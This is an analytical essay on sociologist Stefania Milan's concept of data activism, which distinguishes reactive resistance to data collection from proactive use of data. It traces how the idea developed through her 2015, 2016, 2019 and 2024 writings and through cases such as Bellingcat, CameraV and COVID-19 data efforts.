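# Stefania Milan's concept of data activism and its reactive and proactive forms

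## Big data, citizens' media and the first definition, 2014–2015

The Italian sociologist Stefania Milan gave the name data activism to the ways citizens and civil society groups respond to mass data collection. Some resist the collection, for example by encrypting their messages, which Milan calls reactive data activism. Others use data for a cause, for example by mapping the damage after an earthquake, which she calls proactive data activism. For *Social movements and their technologies* (2013), Milan studied radical technology activists, who run low-power radio stations and independent internet services for social movements. The University of Amsterdam appointed her professor of critical data studies in 2022.

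The wider process behind this is datafication, which turns more and more of human life into data that others can store, analyse and trade. Mejias and Couldry (2019) add in *Datafication* that the purpose is very often economic. Datafication on a social media platform, for example, turns a friendship into a count of "likes".

Encryption and obfuscation are two defences against data collection. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Obfuscation lets the collection continue but makes the data less useful, for example with a browser add-on that hides a person's real searches among random ones. Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, who defined the tactic in *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, started from the premise that refusal is impractical because so many essential transactions involve handing over data. False or ambiguous data at least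 makes it slower and costlier to separate good data from bad.

In her profile at the web journal transversal, Milan places her work where three fields meet. Critical data studies covers data as a product and an instrument of power. Social movement studies covers how people organise to bring about or block change. Science and technology studies covers how societies and their technologies shape each other. In Milan and Minichbauer (2018), *Actualize your Imagination as Narrative and as Infrastructure*, she complained to an interviewer that sociologists of social movements had long treated media and technology as a mere tool, like a pen, with no politics in it.

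### Open data and leaked data

When Milan began work on data activism in 2013 and 2014, people were giving two quite different accounts of big data. The hopeful one described a "data revolution" in which governments were publishing their databases as open data, which anyone may use, reuse and pass on. In *Citizens' Media Meets Big Data*, the article that first set out the concept of data activism at length, Milan and Gutiérrez (2015) give the example of OpenSpending, a website where non-experts could look through more than 13 million government transactions from 66 countries. Crisis mapping was part of the same hopeful account. Volunteers took messages from disaster victims and placed them on a map so that relief workers could see who needed what and where.

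The darker examples came from leaks. In spring 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, released a video of a US Army helicopter shooting Iraqi civilians, and it later released diplomatic cables and military field reports. (Milan and Gutiérrez date the big releases to "since 2012", which cannot be right, because they also report the view that the cables helped set off the Tunisian uprising of 2010–2011.) In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, gave journalists documents that exposed blanket data collection by Western security agencies. Milan and Gutiérrez concluded that access to data is power, and that governments hold this power with the help of private companies, which gather much of the data.

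Snowden's revelations also influenced the concept for a more practical reason. The technology activists Milan knew had warned for years that mobile phones, Google and Facebook were surveillance devices, but few people outside their circle had listened. In her 2018 interview, she recalled that the revelations made the warning concrete for a much wider public, while the activists were trying harder to reach people without technical skills. She wanted to study that change as it happened.

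WikiLeaks is hard to place in only one of the two stories, because its releases showed how much states conceal and also gave journalists and campaigners an enormous supply of data. Milan and Gutiérrez treat it as background and do not assign it to either form of data activism.

### The conference talk

Milan presented the idea in November 2014 at the conference of ECREA, the European association of communication researchers. The media scholar Axel Bruns posted his notes on the talk on 13 November as *The Emergence of Data Activism*, under his blog name, Snurb (2014). Milan opened with an example of civil society using big data for good: the maps people made of the 2010 earthquake in Haiti with Ushahidi, a free platform that gathers reports by phone and web and places them on a map. She then said that big data could also mean big control.

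*The Emergence of Data Activism* already names both forms. It describes reactive data activism as protecting people from surveillance, censorship and control, for example through new encryption tools, and proactive data activism as using existing data to force engagement and social change. Milan and Gutiérrez used slightly different wording a few months later. They dropped censorship, which has no necessary connection with data collection, and defined the reactive form as resistance to intrusions on privacy by companies and governments.

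The phrase "existing data" does not quite fit the Haiti map. Government spending records exist before activists use them, but the people who put the Haiti reports on a map were creating a new dataset. Milan and Gutiérrez kept the restriction in 2015, when they wrote of "available data", yet they also kept crisis mapping among their examples. This small inconsistency leaves open whether the proactive form covers only reusing other people's data or also producing one's own.

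In the talk, Milan worried that a general turn towards data could change which civil society organisations thrive, because many lack the means to work with big data.

### The 2015 definition

The article came out in English and Spanish in *Mediaciones*, a Colombian journal. According to the Spanish version, *Medios ciudadanos y big data* (Milan and Gutiérrez, 2015), the journal received it on 10 November 2014, three days before Bruns posted his notes on the talk. Miren Gutiérrez directed a programme in data analysis and communication at the University of Deusto in Spain and was writing a doctoral thesis on data activism. She published a book on the subject in 2018. Part of the funding came from the European Research Council grant behind Milan's project DATACTIVE.

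Milan and Gutiérrez define data activism as "social practices that take a critical approach to big data". They offer the term as a heuristic for finding and comparing cases. The reactive form aims to resist massive data collection, and the proactive form aims to exploit available data for social change. They call the forms "two facets of the same phenomenon" because both centre on data and information and both rely on software, whether to shield a person's communications or to work on a dataset.

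On its face, the distinction between reactive and proactive data activism is one of aim. But the two forms also differ in whether people see mass data collection as a threat to rights or an opportunity, and in whether they use software that hides data or software that analyses it. Someone who encrypts her email is reactive by all three criteria, and a group that charts government spending is proactive by all three. These criteria can conflict, however. A group that analyses leaked documents to campaign against surveillance uses the tools of the proactive form for the aim of the reactive one, and the 2015 article contains no rule for such a case.

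Milan and Gutiérrez chose to develop only the proactive side of data activism. They define the reactive side and briefly mention encryption and obfuscation, which "put sand into the data collection machine". This focus was reasonable for a paper about journalism and media, but it shaped the general concept. In the abstract, citizens "appropriate and manipulate data for advocacy and social change", which presents the proactive half as the whole. They also describe data activism as a combination of collective organising, the cognitive work of making sense of complex information, and the use of software to manipulate data. This description fits people who analyse a spending database well, but hardly applies to someone who installs an encrypted messaging app.

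Milan and Gutiérrez are also somewhat inconsistent about who can take part. They write that data activism is changing quickly from an elite pursuit into a diffuse one, open to users without special skills. Later, when comparing data activists with radical internet activists, they write that this type of activism demands a high degree of specialisation and technical expertise. Both could be true if a few people write the software and many use it. Milan and Gutiérrez do not make this distinction explicit, and they give no participation figures to show how far the practice had spread by 2015.

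### The debt to citizens' media

Milan and Gutiérrez looked for a vocabulary in media studies, journalism studies, social movement studies and international relations, and mentioned science and technology studies in a footnote. They drew most on media studies, particularly the work of Clemencia Rodríguez, a Colombian communication scholar who coined the term "citizens' media" in 2001.

In *De medios alternativos a medios ciudadanos*, Rodríguez (2009) traces the term "citizens' media" to a trip in 1984, when she and a colleague travelled by mule into the Colombian Andes to film a peasant organisation. At the end of the day someone asked to see the footage, so they connected the camera to a black-and-white television in one of the houses, and the neighbours crowded in. One woman, looking at pictures of her own home, said she had never thought her kitchen could be so pretty. Rodríguez's theories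 about unequal flows of information between rich and poor countries had not prepared her to see a community changing its picture of itself.

She described such changes using the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's view of citizenship as something people do in everyday political practice, rather than a status that a state grants or withholds. Citizens' media are therefore media through which people become citizens in this active sense. A radio station qualifies because of how it changes the people who make it, regardless of its size or licence.

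Milan and Gutiérrez apply this to data. People who learn to handle data gain control over something others had controlled for them, and they practise politics in daily life, outside parliaments and elections. In the closing pages, Milan and Gutiérrez call proactive data activism an advanced form of citizens' media, centred on a critical approach to big data.

Milan and Gutiérrez depart from Rodríguez on who acts. In her account, a collectivity intervenes in the media around it, contests established social codes and relations, and thereby empowers its own community. Data activism also includes things that individuals do alone. Milan and Gutiérrez see a new tension between the individual and the collective, and admit that it may push aside the community that was so important to the older concept.

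How serious this is depends on the tactic. One person can practise obfuscation alone in a browser, but its effect depends on how many people do it, even if they never meet. Howe, in *Surveillance Countermeasures*, points out that a company may be able to filter out false data from a single user but will find it far harder when tens of thousands of people send it. It is doubtful that these people form a collectivity in Rodríguez's sense, because none of them is telling a community's story.

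Rodríguez had a further reason for her new term, which Milan and Gutiérrez do not take up. She disliked the older label "alternative media" because it defines such media by what they are not, and because it implies that they are reactive to the dominant media and accept a lesser status. Milan and Gutiérrez borrowed her concept but named one of their two forms of data activism "reactive". Rodríguez's objection might well apply to that label, which describes people who build encrypted services by what they oppose and conveys little about what they create.

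### Four overlapping fields

The authors sum up their survey in a diagram of four overlapping circles: big data and the technology for analysing it, citizens' media, activism and advocacy, and investigative journalism. The diagram reads clockwise from big data, and each overlap has a name.

| Fields that overlap | What arises there |
|---|---|
| Big data and citizens' media | Civic hacking: technologists and open-data activists use datasets to tackle problems in their community |
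| Citizens' media and activism | Media activism: creative and tactical use of media for social change |
| Activism and journalism | Advocacy journalism: factual reporting that openly takes sides |
| Journalism and big data | Data journalism: the search for stories in complex datasets with computational and statistical methods |
| Big data, journalism and activism | Advocacy data journalism: data journalism with the aim of social change |
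| All four fields | Proactive data activism |

The diagram helps distinguish related practices. A newspaper that analyses hospital records for a story is doing data journalism; if it also campaigns for a change in the law, it is doing advocacy data journalism. The diagram does not include reactive data activism. It also has no name for the overlap of big data and activism without journalism or citizens' media, where a campaign group that employs a statistician would naturally fit. Read strictly, the diagram places a case at the centre only if it belongs to all four fields.

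The authors' main example of data activism across borders is Price of Oil, a website on which the campaign group Oil Change International aims to expose "the true costs of fossil fuels". They regard it as a transnational advocacy network, a term from the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink for groups that share values across borders and use information strategically to influence policy. They write that data is the currency of activism in such a campaign.

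They do not describe the data, but one of the group's tools shows how this worked. In *Follow the Money*, Kretzmann (2010) announced Dirty Energy Money, a site where visitors could look up how much their representatives in the US Congress had taken from the oil, gas and coal industries. The figures came from the Federal Election Commission, which regulates US campaign finance, and the Center for Responsive Politics, a research group. The donations totalled more than $114 million over a decade. Oil Change International then compared donations with votes. Senators who backed a resolution to weaken the Clean Air Act had taken on average two and a half times as much as those who opposed it. Partner organisations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, were to urge their millions of members to press their representatives to refuse the money. These averages cannot show that a donation changed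 a vote, since companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, but they gave the partners something specific to raise with individual senators.

Dirty Energy Money clearly fits three of the four circles: data analysis, an investigation into money and influence, and advocacy. It is harder to count as citizens' media, because a professional organisation built the site and chose the question. Visitors could search the records themselves, which is a kind of empowerment, but a very different one from that of the villagers watching themselves on television. On a strict reading, the project is advocacy data journalism, one step from the centre. It is also not very transnational, since it targets the US Congress. The group's other database fits that criterion better because, according to Earth Track's *Shift the Subsidies*, it tracks money from the World Bank and regional development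 banks to energy projects around the world.

The words "critical approach to big data" raise a bigger difficulty. Oil Change International was critical of the oil industry, but it did not object to the collection of campaign finance data, which it needed to build the site. Milan and Gutiérrez address this by counting advocacy based on data analysis as a form of critical engagement with data. That keeps Price of Oil within the definition, but "critical" then means nearly opposite things for a campaigner who needs more disclosure and a person who encrypts her email.

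## The reactive and proactive forms as set out in 2016

The 2015 article did little more than define the reactive form of data activism. Milan returned to it in *The Alternative Epistemologies of Data Activism* (2016), written with Lonneke van der Velden, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam who had just published a study of an anti-surveillance camera app. The paper treats the reactive and proactive forms as equals, and defines data activism as the practices that "interrogate" the changes datafication brings about.

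This wording makes the definition depend less on the word "critical", which Milan and van der Velden at first put in quotation marks. Under the 2016 definition, a group like Oil Change International counts as data activist simply by engaging with datafication deliberately and for political ends. The size of the dataset hardly matters either, because they count as big data any information task so complex that people need software for it.

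### Threat or opportunity

Reactive data activists see mass data collection as a threat to their values, freedoms and activities. They resist monitoring by states and companies with technical means such as encryption and anonymity networks, which hide who is communicating with whom. Proactive data activists see the growing supply of data as an opportunity. They create, gather and analyse data to denounce an injustice or to support an alternative to the official account of reality.

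| | Reactive data activism | Proactive data activism |
|---|---|---|
| View of datafication | A threat to rights and freedoms | An opportunity for advocacy and social change |
| Typical tactics | Encryption, anonymity networks, obfuscation, civil disobedience, disruption | Creating, collecting, reusing and analysing data |
| State and industry | Usually adversaries | Sometimes partners, especially in developing software |

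The word "create" in the 2016 definition makes it clear that the proactive form includes activists who produce their own dataset, as the Haiti mappers did. The 2015 definition left this open.

Milan and van der Velden chose the prefixes "re-" and "pro-" because the first group responds to threats from outside while the second takes charge. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, since they also write that both groups take a hands-on approach to technology.

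Milan and van der Velden put the two forms under one label because both respond to the same change and treat information as a force that shapes society. They argue that neither resisting data collection nor making use of data can be fully understood alone, though other observers often regarded the two as opposites. They admit that the link may exist only for the researcher, since the activists may not see it.

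The two forms are ideal types, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified categories that help researchers compare real cases. Few real groups will match either one exactly, so Milan and van der Velden place the two forms at the ends of a continuum, along which activists "position and reposition themselves and their tactics". A group might begin by publishing data about police violence and move towards the reactive end when it discovers that the police are monitoring its contributors.

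Milan and van der Velden acknowledge that they had not yet tested the concept in fieldwork, and they call it a working hypothesis. They base their first mapping on desk research and on Milan's earlier studies of radical technology activists. The lack of fieldwork matters most for their claim that reactive activists are hostile to state and industry. Milan knew that attitude from studying the radical activists, but the article gives no new evidence that the wider public who took up encryption after Snowden shared it.

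Activists also seldom described themselves primarily as data activists. Milan and van der Velden conclude that data activism lacked a collective identity, a shared sense of being a "we". Its politics ranged from anarchism to anarcho-capitalism, which would replace the state with private markets. As in 2015, individual acts count as data activism, even entering figures in a spreadsheet, so a person can be a data activist without belonging to a group or knowing the term. Under the article's criteria, however, the action must explicitly address datafication, which should exclude someone whose phone encrypts messages by default. To apply this rule, a researcher has to know what the person intended.

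### Hacktivism and statactivism

Two older concepts partly overlap with data activism. Hacktivism is the use of technical skill for political ends. Milan's chapter *Hacktivism as a Radical Media Practice* (2015) gives the example of Anonymous, an online community that uses disruptive electronic civil disobedience to support digital freedoms. In her definition, hacktivists either act on network infrastructure or exploit its technical features. Milan (2012) had defined "cyberactivism" in the same words.

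Data activists may work on infrastructure, as hacktivists do, but data activism also covers information and knowledge in general. Developing an encrypted messaging service fits both concepts. A website that lists politicians' donors fits only data activism, because it changes what voters can find out without changing the network. Most of what data activism adds to hacktivism is therefore on the proactive side.

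Statactivism, a blend of "statistics" and "activism", is the use of statistics in social struggles. In *Statactivism*, Bruno, Didier and Vitale divide it into disclosure, which is using numbers to denounce a state of affairs, and affirmation, which is using them to bring people in different situations together as one social category.

A French dispute over unemployment figures involved both forms. In 2007, unions and politicians were arguing over the true number of unemployed. Desrosières (2014), a historian of statistics, recounts in *Statistics and Social Critique* how a group of researchers and activists replied that no single true number existed. The group published an estimate for a wider category, which included people with inadequate jobs as well as people with none. Desrosières thought the idea too bold for the moment. To succeed, the group would have needed far more allies in science,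 politics and administration.

Milan and van der Velden name two differences between statactivism and data activism. Data activists also use evidence other than numbers, and the concept of data activism includes the risks of datafication. The first difference holds, since a video of a missile launcher is data but not a statistic. The second is less clear, because French statactivists also practise what they call statistical judo, gaming the indicators that others use to judge them, which closely resembles obfuscation.

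### La Cura, Bellingcat and CameraV

The article opens with three cases. In the summer of 2012 doctors diagnosed the Italian artist and hacker Salvatore Iaconesi with brain cancer. While in hospital he converted his medical data into a form that non-experts could use, published it online and invited anyone to send him a cure. He called the project La Cura, "the cure". More than half a million people contributed advice and emotional support.

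Milan and van der Velden classify La Cura as proactive because Iaconesi took data that had been confined to the medical system and opened it to other uses. Their definition of big data does not depend on size, so it can include one man's medical file. The case also shows how much the two forms can differ in practice, since Iaconesi openly shared his health records, which are among the data that privacy campaigners most want to protect.

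In 2012 Eliot Higgins, an unemployed British finance worker, began to go systematically through YouTube videos of the war in Syria to identify the weapons in them. Two years later he founded Bellingcat, a website for self-taught investigators who work with open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources. Milan and van der Velden count Bellingcat as proactive because it puts a method usually associated with intelligence services to public use and teaches it to others. Higgins depended on datafication because he needed people to upload videos and YouTube to keep them.

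In their view, CameraV represents both forms. It is a phone app from the Guardian Project, which develops privacy software, and WITNESS, which helps human rights activists use video. Van der Velden had studied it under its earlier name, InformaCam. The app deals with metadata, the information attached to a photo or video about when, where and on what device someone made it. In *Secure SmartCam*, WITNESS described the dilemma that journalists and judges verify a video with the same information that repressive regimes use to find activists.

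The developers responded by having the app make two versions of each recording. According to van der Velden's *Forensic devices for activism*, the app uses the phone's sensors to record the time, coordinates, altitude and compass direction, along with nearby mobile phone masts and wireless networks. It also calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if someone altered the image. The user can post a version without the identifying metadata on YouTube and send the full version through an encrypted channel to someone they trust, who can produce it if a court asks for proof. According to Exposing the Invisible, the phone also signs the data with a key that no other device can generate. The recipient can therefore tell that recordings come from the same source even if the sender stays anonymous.

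Stripping and encrypting the metadata is reactive, and using it as evidence is proactive. The two functions can conflict. Van der Velden describes a possible use by migrant workers in the US state of Georgia, whose employers sometimes refused to pay them by denying that they had come to work. Phones with the app could detect one another by Bluetooth, which would document the workers' presence. But a hostile government would also want a record of who was with whom. When van der Velden raised this, the lead developer, Harlo Holmes, conceded the risk and replied that many states already had such data.

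The developers later kept the proactive function in a simpler app, ProofMode, but dropped the encrypted camera. The Guardian Project lists CameraV as no longer active and directs visitors to ProofMode. In its notes on ProofMode, it describes the app as a minimal "reboot" of CameraV that uses cryptography for identity and verification "but not encryption".

CameraV is also an awkward case for the continuum. Moving towards one end of a line means moving away from the other, so an app that does a lot to resist data collection and also makes heavy use of data would have to sit in the middle, beside one that does a little of each. Two separate scales, one for each activity, would distinguish the two apps.

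### The claim about epistemic cultures

Milan and van der Velden see big data as a way of producing knowledge as well as a large store of it. Companies and governments choose what to measure and how to present the results, which they often treat as neutral and infallible. Since people make these choices, data is never simply given, and other people can choose differently. Data activists do this when they collect different data or reinterpret existing data, and they develop their own expertise in the process.

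Milan and van der Velden infer from this that new epistemic cultures are emerging in civil society. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. Researchers who studied laboratories introduced the term in the late 1990s to show that the sciences do not all work alike.

The argument is weakest where it infers new epistemic cultures. A group that publishes its own unemployment figure disputes the official one, but it may have used the same methods as the statistics office. A different epistemic culture would require different standards for making or accepting such figures.

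Milan and van der Velden take as their model Epstein's (1995) study of American AIDS activists, *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, which describes how the activists changed the clinical trials that tested new drugs. Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded people who had taken other medicines. For many patients, however, a trial was the only way to get a promising drug. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already tried another treatment for it.

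The activists argued that these rules were unfair and produced bad science. Some trials could not find enough participants, and some patients lied about their medication to get in. Results from a narrow group might not hold for the varied patients doctors treated.

The activists had to learn the science to make this case. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to learn, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. Researchers began to take the activists seriously. Activists became full voting members of the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and they won support for trials that admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines.

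Milan and van der Velden conclude that the patients succeeded in having their alternative epistemology taken seriously. Epstein is more guarded. He notes that Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had already distinguished "fastidious" trials from "pragmatic" ones that reflect the mess of ordinary medical practice, and that the activists took the pragmatic side. Epstein also found that most of them wanted to take part in science more than to change how it produces knowledge. Some leading activists later moved back towards favouring fastidious trials. As they became experts, a new gap opened between them and the rest of their movement.

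Even so, Epstein's study suggests what evidence for the claim about data activism would look like. He could show that activists had argued for a different rule about who may enter a trial, and that researchers outside the movement had come to accept it. For data activism, a researcher would first have to show that activists judge data by a different standard from the one states or companies use, which would be evidence of a new epistemic culture. If a court, a newspaper or a hospital then adopted that standard, the culture would also have had an effect.

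None of the three opening cases meets this test as the article describes them. The half a million messages to Iaconesi show that people wanted to take part, but not that they had a new way of telling good medical advice from bad. Bellingcat may only have brought many more people into an existing practice. To find out, a researcher would have to compare what its volunteers accept as confirmation of a video with what an intelligence analyst accepts.

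CameraV comes closest, because its developers were trying to write a standard for digital evidence before the courts had settled on one. Van der Velden reports that international courts had little guidance on the matter in 2015. But the app was still a test version, and nobody could yet say how it worked in practice. Sam Gregory of WITNESS also worried that if courts came to insist on the extra metadata, they might disregard valuable footage from people who had no such app.

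Milan and van der Velden leave open how activists decide which data is relevant and "true", whether they treat data any differently from the state or industry, and where critique ends and positivism begins. Positivism is, roughly, the belief that careful observation and measurement yield objective facts about society. Elsewhere in the article, they present data activism as a challenge to the positivism of the "data revolution".

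"Alternative epistemologies" may be too strong a name for what the 2016 paper's own cases show, which is wider access to a familiar epistemology. Bellingcat and CameraV are useful because they promise to establish what really happened. They challenge the idea that only officials and accredited experts can supply proof, but not the idea of proof itself. Similarly, most of Epstein's activists still believed that scientific method could reveal whether a drug worked, and they urgently needed to know.

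### Where the criteria come apart

Activists who perceive a threat and use shielding tactics are not always hostile to the state and industry. Before CameraV, WITNESS and the Guardian Project made ObscuraCam, an app that blurs faces and removes metadata so that nobody can identify the people in a video. WITNESS describes in *Technology and Citizen Witnessing* how it then offered the app as a reference design to companies like YouTube, to make blurring easier for ordinary users.

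The blurring project looks reactive because it shields people from surveillance. But WITNESS was cooperating with a platform owned by Google, one of the largest data collectors in the world. Milan and van der Velden write only that reactive activists "tend to" be adversarial, which suggests that hostility is typical of the form but not essential. On that reading, the project is reactive, and activists' relationship with state and industry no longer helps to classify a case as reactive or proactive.

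People can also use shielding technology without seeing mass data collection as a threat. Milan and van der Velden mention GlobalLeaks, software that lets whistleblowers send documents to journalists through a protected channel. It shields the source with the same kind of technology that reactive activists use, but its purpose is to get hidden information published. The people who run such a channel may not object to mass data collection as such, but they fear that an employer or a government will identify one particular person.

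Anyone who calls data activism "adversarial" also needs to say whom or what it opposes. An investigator who uses YouTube videos to track a government's weapons may strongly oppose that government but be content for YouTube to store the videos. Researchers comparing such cases would do better to record the perceived threat, the tactic and the relationship with each institution separately than to place each case on a single scale.

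## How Milan redrew the distinction, 2017–2025

When Milan and van der Velden called data activism a working hypothesis in 2016, Milan already had funding to test it. DATACTIVE, the project she led from 2015 to 2021, had a budget of €1.5 million from the European Research Council, according to her University of Amsterdam profile. Two of its three research questions were about the reactive and proactive forms, and the third was about how data activism affects civil society groups that work across borders.

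So the team had already drawn the distinction before starting fieldwork. Interviews could add detail to each form, but a project designed this way was unlikely to overturn the division. Even so, one of the main findings was a different division.

### DATACTIVE in the field

According to CORDIS's *Data activism*, a report on the European Union's portal for research results, the team interviewed more than 250 people, including human rights defenders, software developers and policy advocates. The researchers also watched activists at work, at training sessions and at events such as the Internet Freedom Festival. They studied tools too, including Qubes, an operating system that divides a computer into separate compartments so that an attacker who breaks into one does not reach the rest.

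For the data mining, the team developed BigBang, software that analyses the public mailing lists on which engineers and campaigners argue about how to run the internet. Milan knew those lists as a participant. She said in an interview (Milan and Minichbauer) that she and her colleague Niels ten Oever took part in the debates at ICANN, the organisation that manages domain names, and called this "a sort of activism". The DATACTIVE team also wrote on its website that "our research often takes sides".

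Taking sides probably helped the researchers gain the trust of people with good reason to be careful about whom they talk to. It also gave them a sample of defenders, developers and advocates, who can explain why they encrypt or publish data but cannot show how many ordinary users have joined them. The project's definition of data activism had included ordinary users' participation from the start. Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, conceded that resistance to datafication was still largely confined to expert communities.

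Milan summarised the findings for CORDIS's *Civil rights and wrongs*. Data can be a "stake", the object of a political struggle, or part of a "repertoire", the tools activists use in one. The team also found a widening divide between people who appear in official records and the "data poor", who do not. During the COVID-19 pandemic, undocumented migrants and other unregistered people struggled to get care.

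### The data poor and the South(s)

Much of the thinking about the data poor came from Milan's work with the media scholar Emiliano Treré. In 2017 Milan co-founded the Big Data from the South Research Initiative, which studies what datafication does to communities at the margins, and that year she and Treré published *Big Data from the South: The Beginning of a Conversation We Must Have*. In their 2019 article, *Big Data from the South(s): Beyond Data Universalism*, they object to the assumption that datafication works everywhere as it does in the West. They use the plural "South(s)" because they mean many different places and groups, including marginalised people in rich countries.

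This work exposes an assumption in the original distinction, that both forms of activism usually start from data that already exists. The data poor may be harmed by not being counted. An undocumented migrant might need to appear in a health register to get a vaccine, but fear that the immigration police will read it. She has reasons both to seek data collection and to resist it, so neither reactive nor proactive data activism describes her well. Milan, Annalisa Pelizza and Joren Lausberg used the word "dilemma" in the title of a 2020 article on counting migrants in the pandemic.

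A clearer case of proactive data activism occurred in Brazil, where volunteers gathered and published figures when the government denied how serious the virus was. Peter Füssy described their work in *COVID-19 from the Margins* (2021), which Milan and Treré edited with Silvia Masiero. Milan and Treré have continued with the subject, most recently in *Against decolonial reductionism* (2024), on what Latin American thinkers have contributed to decolonising data.

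### Stakes and repertoires

In *From data politics to the contentious politics of data* (2019), Milan and Davide Beraldo, a sociologist on the DATACTIVE team, turned the finding about stakes and repertoires into a grid. One axis runs from data-as-stakes, where people struggle over data itself, to data-as-repertoire, where they use data in a struggle that may be about something else. The other runs from individual practice to collective action.

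Their example of data-as-stakes is a petition for net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Someone can sign it without opening a dataset. Their contrasting example is tracking air pollution. People who measure the air in their street need data, but their goal is cleaner air, and they may not object to datafication.

Beraldo and Milan argue that neither pole is enough on its own, and one of Milan's projects illustrates why. Algorithms Exposed, which ran from 2018 to 2020, developed a browser extension for analysing what Facebook's News Feed showed its users. Her University of Amsterdam profile calls the project data activism in practice. Facebook's power over what people see was at stake, and data about the News Feed was the tool for exposing it. A researcher would have to look at both the stakes and the tool to understand what the project was for and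 how it worked.

The same reasoning helps classify the group that analyses leaked documents to campaign against surveillance, a case for which the 2015 article had no rule. On the 2019 grid, data is both the issue the group campaigns on (its stakes) and the tool it uses (its repertoire). The grid can show this only if stakes and repertoire are roles that data can play at the same time. If they are two ends of a line, the group falls in the middle, and the same information is lost as on the old continuum.

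Beraldo and Milan also admit that earlier work, including their own, had leaned towards either enthusiasm or scepticism about technology. The original contrast between threat and opportunity makes this more likely, since a researcher can easily come to share the attitude of the people she studies. She can ask what role data plays in a struggle without adopting either attitude.

But in leaving out the mood, the grid also loses a useful distinction. A campaigner who wants the government to publish its databases and one who wants it to stop collecting fingerprints are both engaged in collective action with data as the stakes. The grid puts them in the same cell, although one wants more data in circulation and the other wants less. The 2016 distinction between proactive and reactive data activism separates them easily.

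The individual–collective axis is also hard to apply. As with obfuscation, one person can sign a petition alone, but the signature has no force unless others sign too. Whether signing counts as individual or collective depends on whether the researcher is studying the signatory or the campaign.

### Datafied movements

In DATACTIVE's *CFP* (2020), Milan, Beraldo and Cristina Flesher Fominaya invited papers for a special issue on datafication and social movements, and described the field in terms of repertoires. Milan and Beraldo's own contribution, *Data in movement* (2024), shifted the focus from data activists to activists in general. A tenants' group that has never thought about datafication still organises through platforms that record its members and rank its posts. Milan and Beraldo call such movements "datafied movements".

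They examine five things that scholars of social movements study: how groups form, what opportunities the political environment offers, which tactics are available, how activists give meaning to their cause, and how they come to see themselves as a "we". They argue that datafication alters all five. They reason that people's "information diet" shapes public opinion and values, so how information circulates helps make a movement what it is. The Berkman Klein Center's *Data in movement* (2024) quotes the sentence in which they make this point.

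Milan and Beraldo add in a note that datafication also shapes movements that try to withdraw from it, because they have to adapt their practices to escape it. If they are right, no present-day movement could count as not datafied. The term then describes the conditions of a period and cannot distinguish one movement from another, as the 2016 and 2019 schemes try to do.

Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media, pressed this point in his response, *Data as Narrative*. He observes that calling movements datafied is a truism, as Milan and Beraldo acknowledge, because choirs and yoga schools are datafied too. He therefore separates four levels. Datafication changes the general conditions in which every group operates. Specific data can be the object of a struggle, as with India's Aadhaar identity system. A whole infrastructure can also be the object, as when residents of Toronto fought a Google sister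 company's plan for a datafied neighbourhood. Data can also be a method of resistance. In effect, Couldry keeps the categories of stakes and repertoire, divides the stakes into specific data and infrastructure, and adds the general conditions as a level beneath them.

He also thinks activists can become too absorbed in the details of data strategy. He sees a database as a narrative in which a state or company describes the world on its own terms, and he thinks activists need a wider story to contest it.

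Routledge reprinted Milan and Beraldo's article in the book *Contentious Data in Movement* (2025).

### Six tactics of resistance

Milan's essay on resistance, which came out in October 2024, is narrower in scope. She asks how people resist datafication itself, and she groups six tactics by what they act on. Three of them act on technical infrastructure, and she calls these defensive resistance:

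- **Self-defence** means evading surveillance with software or changed habits. Human rights defenders in Russia use encrypted messaging, and many people simply switch off their phone's location feature.
- **Subversion** means disrupting the system. In 2019 protesters in Hong Kong pulled down "smart lampposts" that they feared contained facial recognition. More quietly, shoppers swap loyalty cards to muddle the supermarket's records.
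- **Avoidance** means refusing the system or building another. Some people leave social media. Activist-run internet servers refused to store their users' traffic data when a European directive required it.

The other three act on norms, meanings and rules. Milan calls them productive resistance, a term she takes from Nancy Ettlinger, who uses it for people who create something new with what the digital environment offers:

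- **Literacy** includes "Cryptoparties", where experts teach beginners to protect their communications.
- **Counter-imagination** means telling a different story about a technology. The Brazilian project Chupadados took period-tracking apps, which companies market as empowering for women, and exposed how they turn women's bodies into a source of profit.
- **Advocacy campaigning** means demanding better laws or an end to a practice, through petitions, court cases and alliances.

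Milan now connects reactive data activism with self-defence alone. In 2016 the term also covered obfuscation, civil disobedience and disruption, which fall under subversion in the new scheme. She does not say she is narrowing the term, and a reader could still call subversion reactive.

The word "reactive" also fits less well than before, because someone who encrypts her messages before anyone has tried to read them is doing more than reacting. Milan links self-defence to what Becky Kazansky, another DATACTIVE researcher, calls anticipatory data practices, in which activists try to "play ahead" of future harms.

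Milan uses "productive" in a different sense from "proactive". A Cryptoparty is productive because it spreads knowledge, even though it teaches encryption, the standard reactive tactic. A campaign to ban facial recognition is productive without using any data. The essay has no separate heading for proactive data activism. The Brazilian volunteers who published COVID-19 figures come closest to the old proactive form, but Milan places them under literacy because they countered misinformation.

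Infrastructure and meaning are not always easy to separate. Hiding one's face from a recognition camera counts as avoidance, but CV Dazzle, an art project that uses make-up and hairstyles to defeat face detection, counts as counter-imagination, seemingly because it is also meant for people to look at. Milan quotes Torin Monahan's criticism that such projects turn resistance into an aesthetic matter of individual avoidance, and she acknowledges that activists often combine tactics.

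She ends with warnings, mostly about the defensive side. Artificial intelligence increasingly shapes how authorities govern, but its applications are almost invisible in a city street and hard even for experts to examine, which makes them difficult targets for grassroots groups. Avoidance is becoming impractical because people increasingly need a smartphone app to claim welfare or prove their identity, and they may not be able to give up these services as they could Facebook. Self-defence also requires, or seems to require, technical knowledge, which puts many people off. Milan hopes productive resistance can help by putting technical problems into ordinary language.

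### Four cases under three schemes

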